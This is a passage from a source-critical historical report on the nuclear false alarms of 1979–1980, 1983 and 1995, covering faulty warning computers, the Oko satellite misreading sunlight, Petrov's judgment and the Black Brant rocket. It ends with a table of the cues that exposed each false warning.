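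SAC's response had some justification, because an enemy could attack while a warning system was known to be faulty, and starting engines was easy to reverse. But if a fault is enough to send crews to their bombers even when officers expect it, the telephone line has added very little. The Joint Chiefs soon told commanders to check such warnings against data straight from the sensors before changing their forces' posture.

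### A chip that would not fail again

Over the summer, officials became more certain about the cause faster than the evidence improved. The fact sheet Carter read on 5 June called the cause "as yet undetermined". By 7 June, Brown had traced all three incidents to the minicomputer. A White House memo in the State Department's published records urged an outside commission, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

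Brown instead assembled a task force of outside computer experts under the Pentagon's authority. It spent 11 and 12 June at NORAD, according to another memo on the alarms, Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dinneen's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). By then, according to the National Security Archive, the task force had a "suspect integrated circuit" but was not completely certain of it.

On 12 July, according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD had tested the suspected chip and could not make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Nine days later, Budura's talking points stated without qualification that a bad chip on a transmitter interface board had caused the false indications.

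The strongest support for that conclusion is in an appendix to Hart and Goldwater's report. Ford Aerospace, a NORAD contractor, analysed the June failures with NORAD's engineers and concluded that a 74175, a standard type of chip, had caused them. Texas Instruments, a commercial laboratory in Boulder and the Air Force Academy's chemists all examined silver tarnish that investigators had found on the chip's pins, and agreed that it had not contributed to the failures.

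These four analyses are weaker evidence than they might seem. Three dealt only with tarnish, so they ruled out one reason why the chip might have failed without showing that it had. Only Ford Aerospace's analysis directly blamed the chip, and GAO lists that company among the contractors for the communications segment's software. Faulty software was an obvious alternative explanation, so Ford Aerospace had an interest in the outcome. The chip was also not the only thing wrong with the equipment. According to the same appendix, engineers had corrected wiring errors after checking more than 400 circuits, and had rewired part of the power distribution system, though it does not say that either problem caused the alarms.

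Failure to reproduce the fault does not rule out the chip, because electronic parts can fail intermittently, for instance when they are warm or when the voltage dips, and then work perfectly on a test bench. The same NORAD computer configuration was running in all three incidents, and the error returned on 6 June, within days of when NORAD restored that configuration. This is good evidence that the fault was in the channel B multiplexer, but much weaker evidence about which part of the multiplexer caused the error. NORAD then moved to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which bypassed the minicomputer. That would have stopped the false warnings whether the cause was a chip, a wire or a program.

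Neither explanation of the fault fully accounts for the numbers on the screens. Brown, Hart and Goldwater all say that the fault inserted 2s, but Brown's memo also reports displays of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 missiles on 6 June, which 0s and 2s cannot produce. Borning wrote that the system filled the space with "random digits", which would allow for the 9 and the 6. But 12 of the 14 nonzero digits in the memo's ten false counts are 2s, which would be very unlikely if the digits were random.

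Binary storage may explain why 2s were so common. Computers commonly store a decimal digit as four bits, with 0 as 0000 and 2 as 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. Turning a 0 into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001) takes two wrong bits. The 74175 holds four bits, so one unreliable bit could account for all the 2s, and an occasional wider failure of the chip could account for the 6 and the 9. None of the official accounts gives this explanation, and it depends on how the multiplexer used the chip, which they do not describe. A duty officer could also have misread or misremembered a number that was on his screen for six seconds, though that would do little to explain the 6.

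## Why did Soviet satellites report five missiles in 1983, and what did Petrov do?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. A satellite had detected something real, most likely sunlight, which the software had classified as rocket flames. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the satellites and radars had worked properly, and NORAD's computers had produced the false warnings.

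The evidence on the 1983 alarm is much thinner than on the American ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes documents on Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, first made the alarm public in 1993. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Pozdeev, 2019), a book for the centenary of his birth, reprints his account beside the recollections of two generals who dealt with the alarm as younger officers. The two generals disagree with Votintsev and with Petrov on several points.

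### Flames against dark space

American early-warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth, so they had to pick out a missile's flame among sunlit clouds and snow. Oko's designers instead aimed their satellites at the edge of the Earth. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile seen from this angle stands out against black space once it has climbed five or ten miles. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow near the edge crosses a long stretch of atmosphere, which weakens it before it reaches the satellite.

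To get this view, the satellites followed long elliptical orbits, passing about 600 km above the Earth in the south and 39,700 km above it in the north. Each orbit took just under 12 hours. A satellite moves slowly near the top of its orbit, so once a day it could spend several hours high over northern Europe, with a view across the Arctic to the American missile fields. The satellite could be no more than about 12 degrees above the missile's horizon, according to Podvig's 2002 history of the system. If it were higher, the Earth would be behind the flame and the sensor could not pick it out.

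The Soviet Union chose this design partly because its sensors were less capable. In addition, a satellite in a stationary orbit over the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had not put relay stations in allied countries. The satellites also did not last long enough to justify the higher cost of launching them into a stationary orbit.

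Each satellite's main infrared sensor used a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across. The satellite probably also carried several smaller telescopes with a wide view of the Earth. Computers on the ground analyzed the main sensor's data to detect launches, and operators could also look at the wide-angle picture themselves.

The designers knew that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds could blind a satellite. They planned nine orbits, spaced about 40 degrees apart, so that several satellites could watch the same missile fields at once and would be less likely to all be blinded together.

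### An unfinished system

On the night of the alarm, seven satellites were working. The Soviet Union had launched two more that year, but one failed to reach its working orbit in July and the other destroyed itself in August, less than four months after launch. Until 1981 the satellites flew in a trial arrangement from which they could not see the operational missile bases, and they were probably watching American test launches from Vandenberg in California.

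The military formally accepted Oko in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Votintsev wrote that its performance still "left much to be desired". The satellites had to filter out thousands of aircraft taking off on afterburners every day and the lights of American cities at night. Engineers did not yet fully understand how solar flares affected the equipment, or what happened when a satellite passed from sunlight into the Earth's shadow. By his account, the system did not meet its requirements until the mid-1980s.

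Vasily Lata, a retired general, went further in letters quoted in *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from PIR Center, a Russian research group. He said that the satellites were still in pilot operation in September 1983 and not yet connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. That is hard to reconcile with the formal acceptance of 1982. Oko may have been officially on duty while its engineers were still debugging it. Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, according to a case study by Chatham House, a research institute in London.

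### Sun, clouds and Cosmos 1382

The best-known explanation of the alarm is in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), which identifies Cosmos 1382 as the satellite watching the United States at the time, from near the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, but the American missile fields were in daylight. The sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, had lined up.

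Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so very little of it reaches any one satellite. Forden and his co-authors argued that, near the autumn equinox, the angles were right for high clouds over Malmstrom to reflect sunlight like mirrors, sending much more of it towards Cosmos 1382. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. The reflection could then have looked as bright as a missile's exhaust, and the system would have reported a series of launches as successive clouds reflected the sunlight.

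Forden and colleagues could calculate the positions of the sun and the satellite, but they acknowledged that the clouds were a guess. Without clouds, their explanation has nothing to reflect sunlight toward the satellite and no reason for the count to reach five. The alignment was also looser than they made it sound. They wrote that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have continued to the sun. But just after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana and the sun was well above the horizon, while the satellite was viewing the area almost horizontally. The sun, Malmstrom and the satellite could have been in line on a map, but the light would still have had to change direction sharply at the clouds.

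They found some support for the cloud explanation in the Soviet Union's use, from 1984, of a backup satellite in a stationary orbit with a different view of the missile fields. However, according to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and they matched the first. A mirror-like reflection toward one satellite should not have reached another at a different angle. Podvig's description of the checks made that night does not include this check, but if Chatham House is right, the cloud explanation is at best incomplete.

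The explanation also depends on the date, because an argument based on the equinox would not work in July, when the sun is much further north. Votintsev and a semi-official Russian history both placed the alarm in July 1983, but this is probably a mistake. Nikolai Sobinov, who had taken command of the satellite unit that year, dated the alarm to the night of 25 to 26 September and remembered it as the occasion of his first meeting with Votintsev in his new post. People tend to remember such meetings, and Petrov gave the same date.

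In 2002, Podvig attributed the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the sun. He cited another analysis by Forden, so his account is hardly independent support. In 2025 he added, citing Votintsev, that a Soviet commission had reportedly found that the software mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. Votintsev himself said the program was not ready for "heightened solar activity", which sounds more like flares than reflections.

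Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel in the department that ordered the equipment, took part in the inquiry and gave a third version. He argued that the alarm came just as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night, and he thought the sudden light had briefly dazzled the sensor. His remedy was to collect data on many such crossings and "teach" the programs to allow for them.

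These accounts differ about where the light came from, but they agree that the software should have rejected it. Gavrilin also acknowledged that the inquiry had little evidence. Air crash investigators have wreckage and witnesses, but this fault had occurred on a spacecraft tens of thousands of kilometres away, and the inquiry had some telemetry at best. "After that, only brainstorming," he wrote. The Soviet investigators were therefore also inferring the cause, although they had data that Forden and his colleagues lacked.

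### The night of 26 September

Petrov was born in Vladivostok in 1939, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, and was 44 that September. He was deputy head of the department that looked after Oko's algorithms and programs, and he took regular 12-hour shifts in the command post to stay familiar with the system. He was proud of the posting, which he called "beyond my wildest dreams" in an interview for WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). Chatham House says he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

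BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) reports one of Petrov's fullest accounts, which he gave to the BBC's Russian service. A siren went off and a big red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He sat still for a few seconds. About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, and then the system reported a third, fourth and fifth. The message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

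The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. The operators watching the satellite's picture could not see any missiles. Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at a higher headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned. If he was wrong, warheads would soon land. After 23 minutes none had, and he knew he had been right.

Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS, in an interview quoted by PIR Center, that he made the call after two minutes. That leaves little time for five alerts and a round of checks, unless he was counting from the last alert. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, says he had ten minutes to decide.

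### What he was supposed to do

Many accounts say Petrov kept the alarm to himself. Forden says Petrov refused to pass it on. The BBC article says he broke his instructions by deciding not to report it, but also describes him phoning headquarters to report a malfunction.

Sobinov's version makes more sense. He wrote that the unit's command post did send the information to the main early-warning command post, and that Petrov then told the officers there it was false. Podvig says the computer forwarded the alarm automatically, and he thinks it reached the General Staff. Votintsev, however, praised Petrov for keeping the false information from the main early-warning post. Gavrilin wrote that the alarm stayed inside the warning system and never reached the country's main command posts.

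Sobinov is the better witness on the first step because he commanded the unit that sent the message and went to its command post that night. Gavrilin could still be right that the alarm stopped at the next level. Forden and his co-authors noted that, in Petrov's later account, his superiors seemed to be calling him for more information, which suggests that they already knew about the alarm. Either way, Petrov could not have hidden the alarm from everyone, but he could tell his superiors whether to believe it.

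Sources disagree on whether he was allowed to do that. According to PIR Center, Petrov was supposed only to report the alarm, not analyse it, so that the main centre could check it against other sensors. Petrov told the BBC that the rules required him to go by the computer readouts, and that the operators watching the picture were only a support service. But Forden and his co-authors describe Petrov's centre as responsible for validating satellite warnings, and Sobinov told Votintsev that Petrov had acted correctly under his instructions.

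Perhaps the instructions required a prompt report and left room for the duty officer's assessment. If so, Petrov followed the procedure but went against its spirit by giving his own judgment more weight than the computer's. Podvig noted in a 2022 piece for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that Oko's designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people. He thought it took courage for Petrov to call and insist that the computer was wrong.

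### Why he did not believe it

Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. His briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he said that nobody starts a war with only five. The small number was good evidence against a planned first strike, but much weaker evidence against an accidental or unauthorised launch. It also depended on luck, because if many more clouds had reflected sunlight, the false attack would have looked more like the one he had learned to expect.

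He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, which was less obvious in 1983 than it may seem now. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks before the alarm.

His other reasons came from knowing the equipment. He knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. He was also suspicious because the target had passed all of the 28 or 29 checks that the system required, and he doubted that a real one could have done so in those conditions. An officer who knew less about the software might have taken the "highest" rating as a reason to trust the alert.

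The lack of visual confirmation is harder to weigh because accounts of the visual check differ. Podvig says the check did not confirm the launches, which would count against them if the operators had a clear view. Chatham House says poor weather made a visual check impossible, in which case the operators' failure to see anything meant very little. Petrov's interviews also vary, according to PIR Center. In some he said he was forbidden to use the operators' observations, and in others he said their failure to see missiles helped him decide. Both statements could be true, because he may have relied on observations he was forbidden to use.

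Some accounts add that Soviet radars had detected nothing, but this can't have helped Petrov much at the time. Missiles took about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could give at most about 15 minutes of warning, so they would have detected nothing during his ten minutes even in a real attack. The BBC article mentions "satellite radar operators" who had registered no missiles, but they may have been the people watching the satellite picture.

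Petrov never claimed to have been certain that the alarm was false, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. He probably did not work through a list of reasons that night, and some may have become clearer to him as he retold the story. His doubts about the software and the number of missiles are the most believable, since the first came from his daily work and the second from his briefings.

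### The sceptics

The alarm was hardly routine, although PIR Center's article calls it "an ordinary routine moment" that the Western press turned into a legend. Lata himself said it took the duty officers completely by surprise, Gavrilin said the system had produced a false warning of the highest degree of danger, and the minister of defence ordered an inquiry. The article's strongest point, which Podvig also stresses, is that Petrov did not decide whether to launch missiles.

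The article also describes what looks like a real inconsistency in Petrov's account. He told a Russian newspaper that his command post had a red button under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached, while Lata says there was never such a button at Serpukhov-15. Neither man offers any proof. The button would not have affected the alarm in either case, so the dispute is mainly a reason to be cautious about the more colourful details in Petrov's interviews.

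Votintsev's memoir also has problems. He described a "mass" launch of missiles, while Sobinov remembered single launches, which fits Petrov's five much better. Sobinov had no wish to flatter Petrov, and called the Western awards "political speculation" meant to play up a Russian military threat. Yet he confirmed the most important parts of Petrov's story: that Petrov was on duty, judged the alarm to be false, and reported this to the main command post.

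### Three days of argument

Votintsev arrived at the command post within hours, heard Sobinov's report and asked about details. He did not reproach the crew, according to Sobinov, and later said that Petrov had acted competently.

Accounts differ on who chaired the inquiry. Votintsev recalled that it was General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff, while Gavrilin named Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy minister of defence. Votintsev led the group that worked near Serpukhov. Gavrilin described three days and nights with hardly any sleep, in a room full of smoke from Votintsev's cigarettes.

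Votintsev and his staff tried to prove that the equipment's developers and the department that had ordered it were at fault. The developers tried to blame the way the crew had operated it. Contractors were used to shifting blame, because a firm found responsible for a failed satellite owed the ministry about 3 million roubles. Gavrilin worried that the better debaters would win and nobody would find the real cause. Votintsev very reluctantly accepted Gavrilin's explanation about the line between day and night.

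Votintsev wrote that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, accepted the findings without questions or reprisals, but the semi-official history that Podvig cites mentions a "stern conversation" between Ustinov and the system's chief designer.

Petrov said that Votintsev praised him at first, but that investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened. The BBC reports that he was officially reprimanded a few days later for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. If he had been decorated, he said in 2004, "someone would have had to take the rap", most likely the distinguished scientists who had designed the system.

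Gavrilin's account partly supports this, since the developers did try to blame the crew. But Petrov's own commander defended the crew, and the inquiry eventually blamed the software. A reprimand for poor notes does not prove that anyone was punishing him for his decision, since the investigators had very little data and a minute-by-minute log would have been valuable to them.

Petrov gave different reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health, the logbook and the search for a scapegoat. PIR Center says that the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same article that Votintsev was the first to mention the incident, in 1993. Petrov told the BBC that he had kept silent for ten years because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the Soviet army.

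## Why did a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm in 1995?

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket off the coast of Norway, on its way to study the northern lights. The rocket was unexpected and looked like an American submarine-launched missile. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, said publicly the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Petrov's alarm, by contrast, had stayed secret for ten years.

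As far as anyone outside Russia knows, the equipment worked. The radars tracked a real rocket, but it was misidentified. Norway had sent a letter about the launch five weeks earlier, but the radar crews apparently never heard of it. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2004) points out that the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, so most of what follows comes from technical reconstructions, interviews and press reports.

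### Waiting for the aurora

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, a type of sounding rocket, which carries instruments into space and falls back without going into orbit. American and Norwegian scientists launched it from Andøya, an island off northwestern Norway. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, they wanted to know what causes a fountain of electrically charged gas that rises thousands of miles from the upper atmosphere on the daylight side of the Earth. The rocket carried seven instruments north over the Svalbard islands, reached a height of about 1,450 km and came down on the polar ice.

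The scientists could not choose the launch day in advance because they had to wait for the right conditions. Deehr lists these in *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, a University of Alaska report on the mission, and they include green arcs of aurora against a red background. The chief scientist watched the sky and the solar wind data from an observatory on Svalbard until the conditions were right. According to the countdown sheet, the rocket launched at 06:24:48 Universal Time, which was 9:24 a.m. in Moscow. It took about 12 minutes to reach its peak, and the scientists lost its signal after 19 minutes and 45 seconds.

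Scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya before this one, but the Black Brant XII was larger and flew much higher than the Russian crews were used to.

### Half a rocket

The Russian radar at Olenegorsk is about 730 km east of Andøya. At that distance, the curve of the Earth hides anything lower than roughly 40 km, so the radar could not detect the launch itself.

Forden and colleagues worked out that the radar would have detected only the later part of the four-stage rocket's flight, which resembled the beginning of a flight by a Trident, the main American submarine-launched missile. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to pick up. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it up into view. It then trailed the fourth stage at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile.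 The fourth stage was still burning, and it moved like a Trident on its second stage. Finally, the rocket threw off its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does.

A Trident missile is far bigger than a Black Brant rocket, but the radar's resolution was too low to show the difference. According to Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, the radar could measure the position and speed of each stage but not its size. A computer then compared those measurements with a stored database and identified the rocket as a Trident, he writes.

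This reconstruction shows that the two flights were easy to confuse, but Forden and his co-authors did not have the Russian radar data, so they could not show exactly what the Russian computer did. They called it a "near certainty" that the computers would raise an alarm at this combination of signals.

Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the missile-warning system, gave a less specific account. According to the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that the duty officer reported a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. If so, the officer had placed the launch on land, which would rule out a submarine-launched Trident. But Andøya is on the coast, and the crew had to estimate the launch point by projecting the track backwards. A small error would have moved the estimate out to sea, where Wright says the rocket appeared to originate.

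Sokolov also said that on a flatter path the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, so a rocket with that range could easily have reached it.

### Why one missile was enough

Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The 1995 alarm involved a single rocket, which was flying away from Russia.

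The usual explanation is that Russian officers feared a blinding attack. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can disrupt radar over a large area, so an attacker might set one off to hide the missiles coming behind it. Forden and colleagues found that the Black Brant flew straight across the path that Minuteman missiles would take from their main bases to Moscow. A Trident on that course could have released several warheads and exploded them along the route, leaving the radars unable to count the attacking missiles. An officer who feared this would not have been reassured by seeing only one missile, or by seeing it head north.

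Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gave a simpler reason in an interview with the American documentary series *Frontline*. He said Russian planners considered the Trident missile the most dangerous American weapon because it was accurate, powerful and close to Moscow, so they took any unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously.

It is less clear whether anyone on duty that morning was thinking about a blinding attack. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of the incident, including two Russian ones from 2014 that describe the blinding scenario in almost identical words and probably share a source. A third writer, Mikhail Rodkin, said in 2018 that the Russian military had been studying this kind of single-missile attack at the time. But officers from a warning station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that they had sorted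 the matter out quickly. The rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, the largest island of Svalbard, and one officer said this called for "no extraordinary actions on our part".

Satellite data gave another reason to doubt that an attack was under way. A blinding attack makes sense only if other missiles follow, and Forden and colleagues concluded that Russian satellites were monitoring the American ICBM fields and detected no launches. But the satellites could not reliably detect launches at sea, so other submarines could have launched more Tridents.

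### The letter of 21 December

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the foreign ambassadors in Oslo that scientists would launch three rockets from Andøya between 15 January and 10 February, at some time between 5 a.m. and noon. One was a four-stage Black Brant XII, and the other two were small weather rockets. The ministry gave coordinates for the areas where each stage should fall and asked the ambassadors to inform their governments. It said no reply was necessary, so Norway would not have known whether the warning had reached the Russian military.

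To be useful, the letter had to go from the embassy to the foreign ministry in Moscow, then to the defence ministry and the General Staff, and finally to the warning centre and the radar stations. Accounts differ on where it stopped. Chatham House cites a claim that the foreign ministry made an error and never told the military, and another, from the American senator Pat Roberts, that the letter got lost in the mail. Alexander Pikayev, whom Frontline's *alexander pikayev* describes as the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, thought it disappeared either between the two ministries or inside the defence ministry. He had surveyed the early-warning system in 1997 but evidently had not found out exactly where the letter was lost.

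*norwegian rocket incident*, an encyclopedia article reposted on doc.surf, quotes an anonymous Russian general who gave another explanation. He said that Norway had asked Russia to notify seafarers, and that foreign ministry officials took this literally: "sailors knew of the event. Not the military." This is weak evidence, and the phrase he quoted is not in Norway's letter. But the letter does include a warning to "seagoing traffic" about the impact areas, and it does not mention radar crews or missile warning. An official could easily have sent it to the shipping authorities and assumed that was enough.

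It is also possible that the letter reached the military and somebody filed it as routine. After 600 launches, another notice from Andøya would hardly have stood out, and the letter did not give the rocket's weight or peak height. Only someone who plotted the coordinates would have noticed that the last stage was due to land about 1,800 km to the north.

If the radar crews had received the letter, they could have checked for an innocent explanation by comparing the rocket's path with the coordinates in it. They would still have known only that a rocket might go up on any morning in a 27-day period, and the letter would not have stopped a computer from matching the track to a Trident. In January 1999 Norway again notified Russia and launched a research rocket. The Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A “ROUTINE” EVENT THIS TIME* reports that the Russian missile forces announced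 the same day that their sensors had tracked it and that it posed no threat. The notice may have got through that time, though the officers were also unlikely to have forgotten the 1995 launch from Andøya.

### Ten minutes of tracking

Blair gave the most detailed description of the Russian response, though he presented much of it as his belief. The radar crew had never seen a research rocket like this one and decided the question was "above their pay grade". They passed it to the early-warning centre outside Moscow and to the General Staff's wartime command post at Chekhov, south of the city. Officers there could not identify the rocket either. By Blair's account, the General Staff then activated the nuclear briefcases and began an emergency conference.

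Russian procedures allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate, and Blair thought confusion may have taken up eight of them. He said the strategic forces received some orders to raise their readiness. But nobody moved the mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded warheads onto bombers. He would have expected both steps if the leadership had believed a Trident was heading for Moscow.

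Frontline's *a close call*, a short retelling of the incident, is much more dramatic. In this version, the rocket seemed to be heading for Moscow, submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat, and Russian commanders waited four minutes for the order to launch. It has the mysterious objects falling into the sea eight minutes after the alarm, which is hard to reconcile with the countdown sheet. At that point, a discarded stage might have been coming down, but the instruments would have been near the top of their flight, hundreds of kilometres above the ice. They were still sending data almost 20 minutes after launch.

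General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the military institute responsible for strategic nuclear planning, rejected this picture altogether. In another interview, Frontline's *general vladimir dvorkin*, he said that Russia had not taken even the first step toward retaliation. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in making Russian command and control look safe. His account does not necessarily contradict Blair's, since an order to raise readiness is not yet retaliation.

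Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted by Russia Matters, had heard that the alert never reached the launch crews at the missile bases. According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". These accounts suggest that higher headquarters may have received a warning, but that no crew prepared to fire a missile.

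The sources agree more closely on how long the alarm lasted. Wright says the Russians needed about ten minutes to establish that the rocket was not what it had seemed. Forden and colleagues cite a report that Russian leaders followed it for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its peak. This fits the launch data, because the rocket peaked about 12 minutes after launch and would have needed a minute or two to climb into the radar's view. According to a 2020 Russian newspaper article, people who were present remembered a crisis of about half an hour, but they may have included the time it took to stand everyone down.

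The crew probably knew sooner than that where the rocket would land. Once its last engine stopped, only gravity determined its path, and a few radar measurements would have been enough to predict an impact far from Russia. That prediction alone would not have ruled out a blinding attack, in which the warhead would explode high above the Earth. If officers were considering that possibility, it would explain why they kept watching for so long.

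### Yeltsin's briefcase

The Cheget, the Russian nuclear briefcase, is a portable communications terminal. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. It displays warning data, lets the three men talk to each other, and allows the president to send a code giving the military permission to launch. It cannot fire missiles by itself. Officers of the General Staff would have to check the president's code and then send the launch orders. Pikayev said Yeltsin's case was activated only "passively" in 1995, meaning that he opened it and looked at the information but did not authorise anything.

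It is disputed whether he did even that while the rocket was in the air. In a statement published in the Financial Times on 27 January, Yeltsin said that he had "yesterday used for the first time" his black suitcase, had instantly contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". He could not have followed the beginning of the flight live, because Russian radars had missed it and officers then had to pass the alarm up to him. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have watched a recording.

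Yeltsin also had a reason to talk about the briefcase. The newspaper Kommersant pointed out on the same day that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military superpower, and that the Norwegian rocket had provided a useful reminder of Russia's nuclear weapons. Its reporter, Veronika Kutsilo, wrote that Yeltsin "could have intentionally referred to the briefcase" for this purpose. This was a political interpretation of his statement, not based on knowledge of what had happened inside the command system. It is also compatible with a real alert, which Yeltsin would have had as much reason to publicise.

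Izvestia reported a different motive in August 1997. Its unnamed sources said a 1995 proposal would have put missile defence under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, who ran Russia's land-based missiles, and the incident gave the officers who stood to lose their independence a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were. The warning-station officers in the article could describe how the rocket had looked on radar, but they would not have known what was happening in the president's office. Generals who wanted to impress Yeltsin could have staged a scene the next day or sent him a doubtful alarm while the rocket was still climbing.

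Two months later, in the PONARS Eurasia memo *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov wrote that the warning had automatically activated the whole system "up to the top", including Yeltsin's briefcase, before the alert returned to normal within minutes. He had worked in the Russian foreign ministry but left in 1992, so he must have learned this from others. He also used the incident to test whether Russia had a "dead hand" system that would launch missiles automatically after a warning, and concluded that it did not. An alarm that reached the president without launching anything would support that conclusion better than one that stopped at the warning centre.

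Dvorkin's brief remark that the military passed the information to the president may be better evidence. He thought the incident posed no danger, so he had little reason to exaggerate how far the alarm had gone. But he did not say when Yeltsin received the information or whether it came through the Cheget.

In 2004 Podvig wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, but in 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin and had probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army. He found it "quite plausible" that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. He based this on his knowledge of Russian procedures and on conversations with people who understood the system, but did not cite a document or anyone who had taken part in the staging. His argument is strong on how the system would normally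 treat a single missile, but weaker if officers took this one for the start of a blinding attack.

The date is a problem for the staging theory. If Yeltsin spoke on 26 January, "yesterday" meant the 25th, the day of the launch. If officials had staged the scene on the 26th, he would have been mistaken or lying about something that had happened only hours earlier.

Chatham House leaves open another possibility, that Yeltsin became involved on the day of the launch but only after the rocket had landed on the polar ice. His generals could have used the Cheget to brief him later on 25 January. This would fit his "yesterday", Dvorkin's vague statement and Podvig's doubts about a live alarm, and a recording would explain how he followed the rocket from beginning to end. But no witness has described such a briefing, and Dvorkin said that nobody ever investigated the incident, so there may be no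 official report to confirm it.

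## How did people recognise that the warnings were false?

People recognised false alarms by comparing the warning with something else, such as another sensor, a colleague's screen or their own idea of how a nuclear war would begin. They did not need to find the cause to reject a warning. Petrov did not know that reflected sunlight had set off his alarm, and the American officers of June 1980 had not heard of the faulty chip.

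The clearest record of people checking a warning against other evidence is from June 1980. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another. In the other false alarms, people had fewer or different cues.

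| Cue | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A second sensor detected nothing** | Yes. Satellites and radars were working and showed no launches. | Yes. No satellite or radar reported a missile. | Little help. Radars could not have detected missiles yet, and accounts of the visual check differ. | Partly. Satellites showed no launches from American missile fields, but could not reliably cover the sea. | Design |
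| **Impossible or inconsistent numbers** | None reported. The display showed a coherent mass attack. | Yes. The count jumped from 2 to 200, and 220 missiles had "already impacted". | No, though the reliability rating looked too good. | None reported. | Design of the display, plus training |
| **Command posts saw different things** | No. | Yes. | None reported. | None reported. | Design, helped by luck |
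| **Attack too small to make sense** | No. More than 200 missiles. | Only for the first 18 seconds. | Yes. Five missiles. | Doubtful. One rocket, but perhaps a blinding attack. | Belief |
| **Low political tension** | Disputed. | No. | No. | Yes. | Belief |
| **Distrust of the equipment** | None reported. | Yes, by 6 June. | Yes. | None reported. | Belief, from experience |

In 1995, the radar was tracking a real object, so the crew could also work out where it would land. The other three alarms lacked this cue.

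### What the equipment provided

In his Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980, Harold Brown explained that the boards displaying the computer's missile counts also displayed indications from the sensors. The duty officers could easily see that the computer was counting 200 missiles while the sensors indicated none, and Brown wrote that this made them suspect a false alarm from the beginning. NORAD's talking points, *3/6 June False Indications*, add that the Pave Paws radars had reported nothing.

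Forden argues that in three of the four incidents, all except 1983, officials stood down because satellites showed no massive attack. His argument is weaker for 1995 than for the two American cases because Russian satellite coverage had a gap at sea.

Checking a warning against other sensors is reliable only if those sensors are working and no unrelated missiles are in flight. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, Scott Sagan warned that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. This was quite possible, since the Soviet Union held training launches in March 1980, and real missiles would have seemed to confirm any false display at that time.

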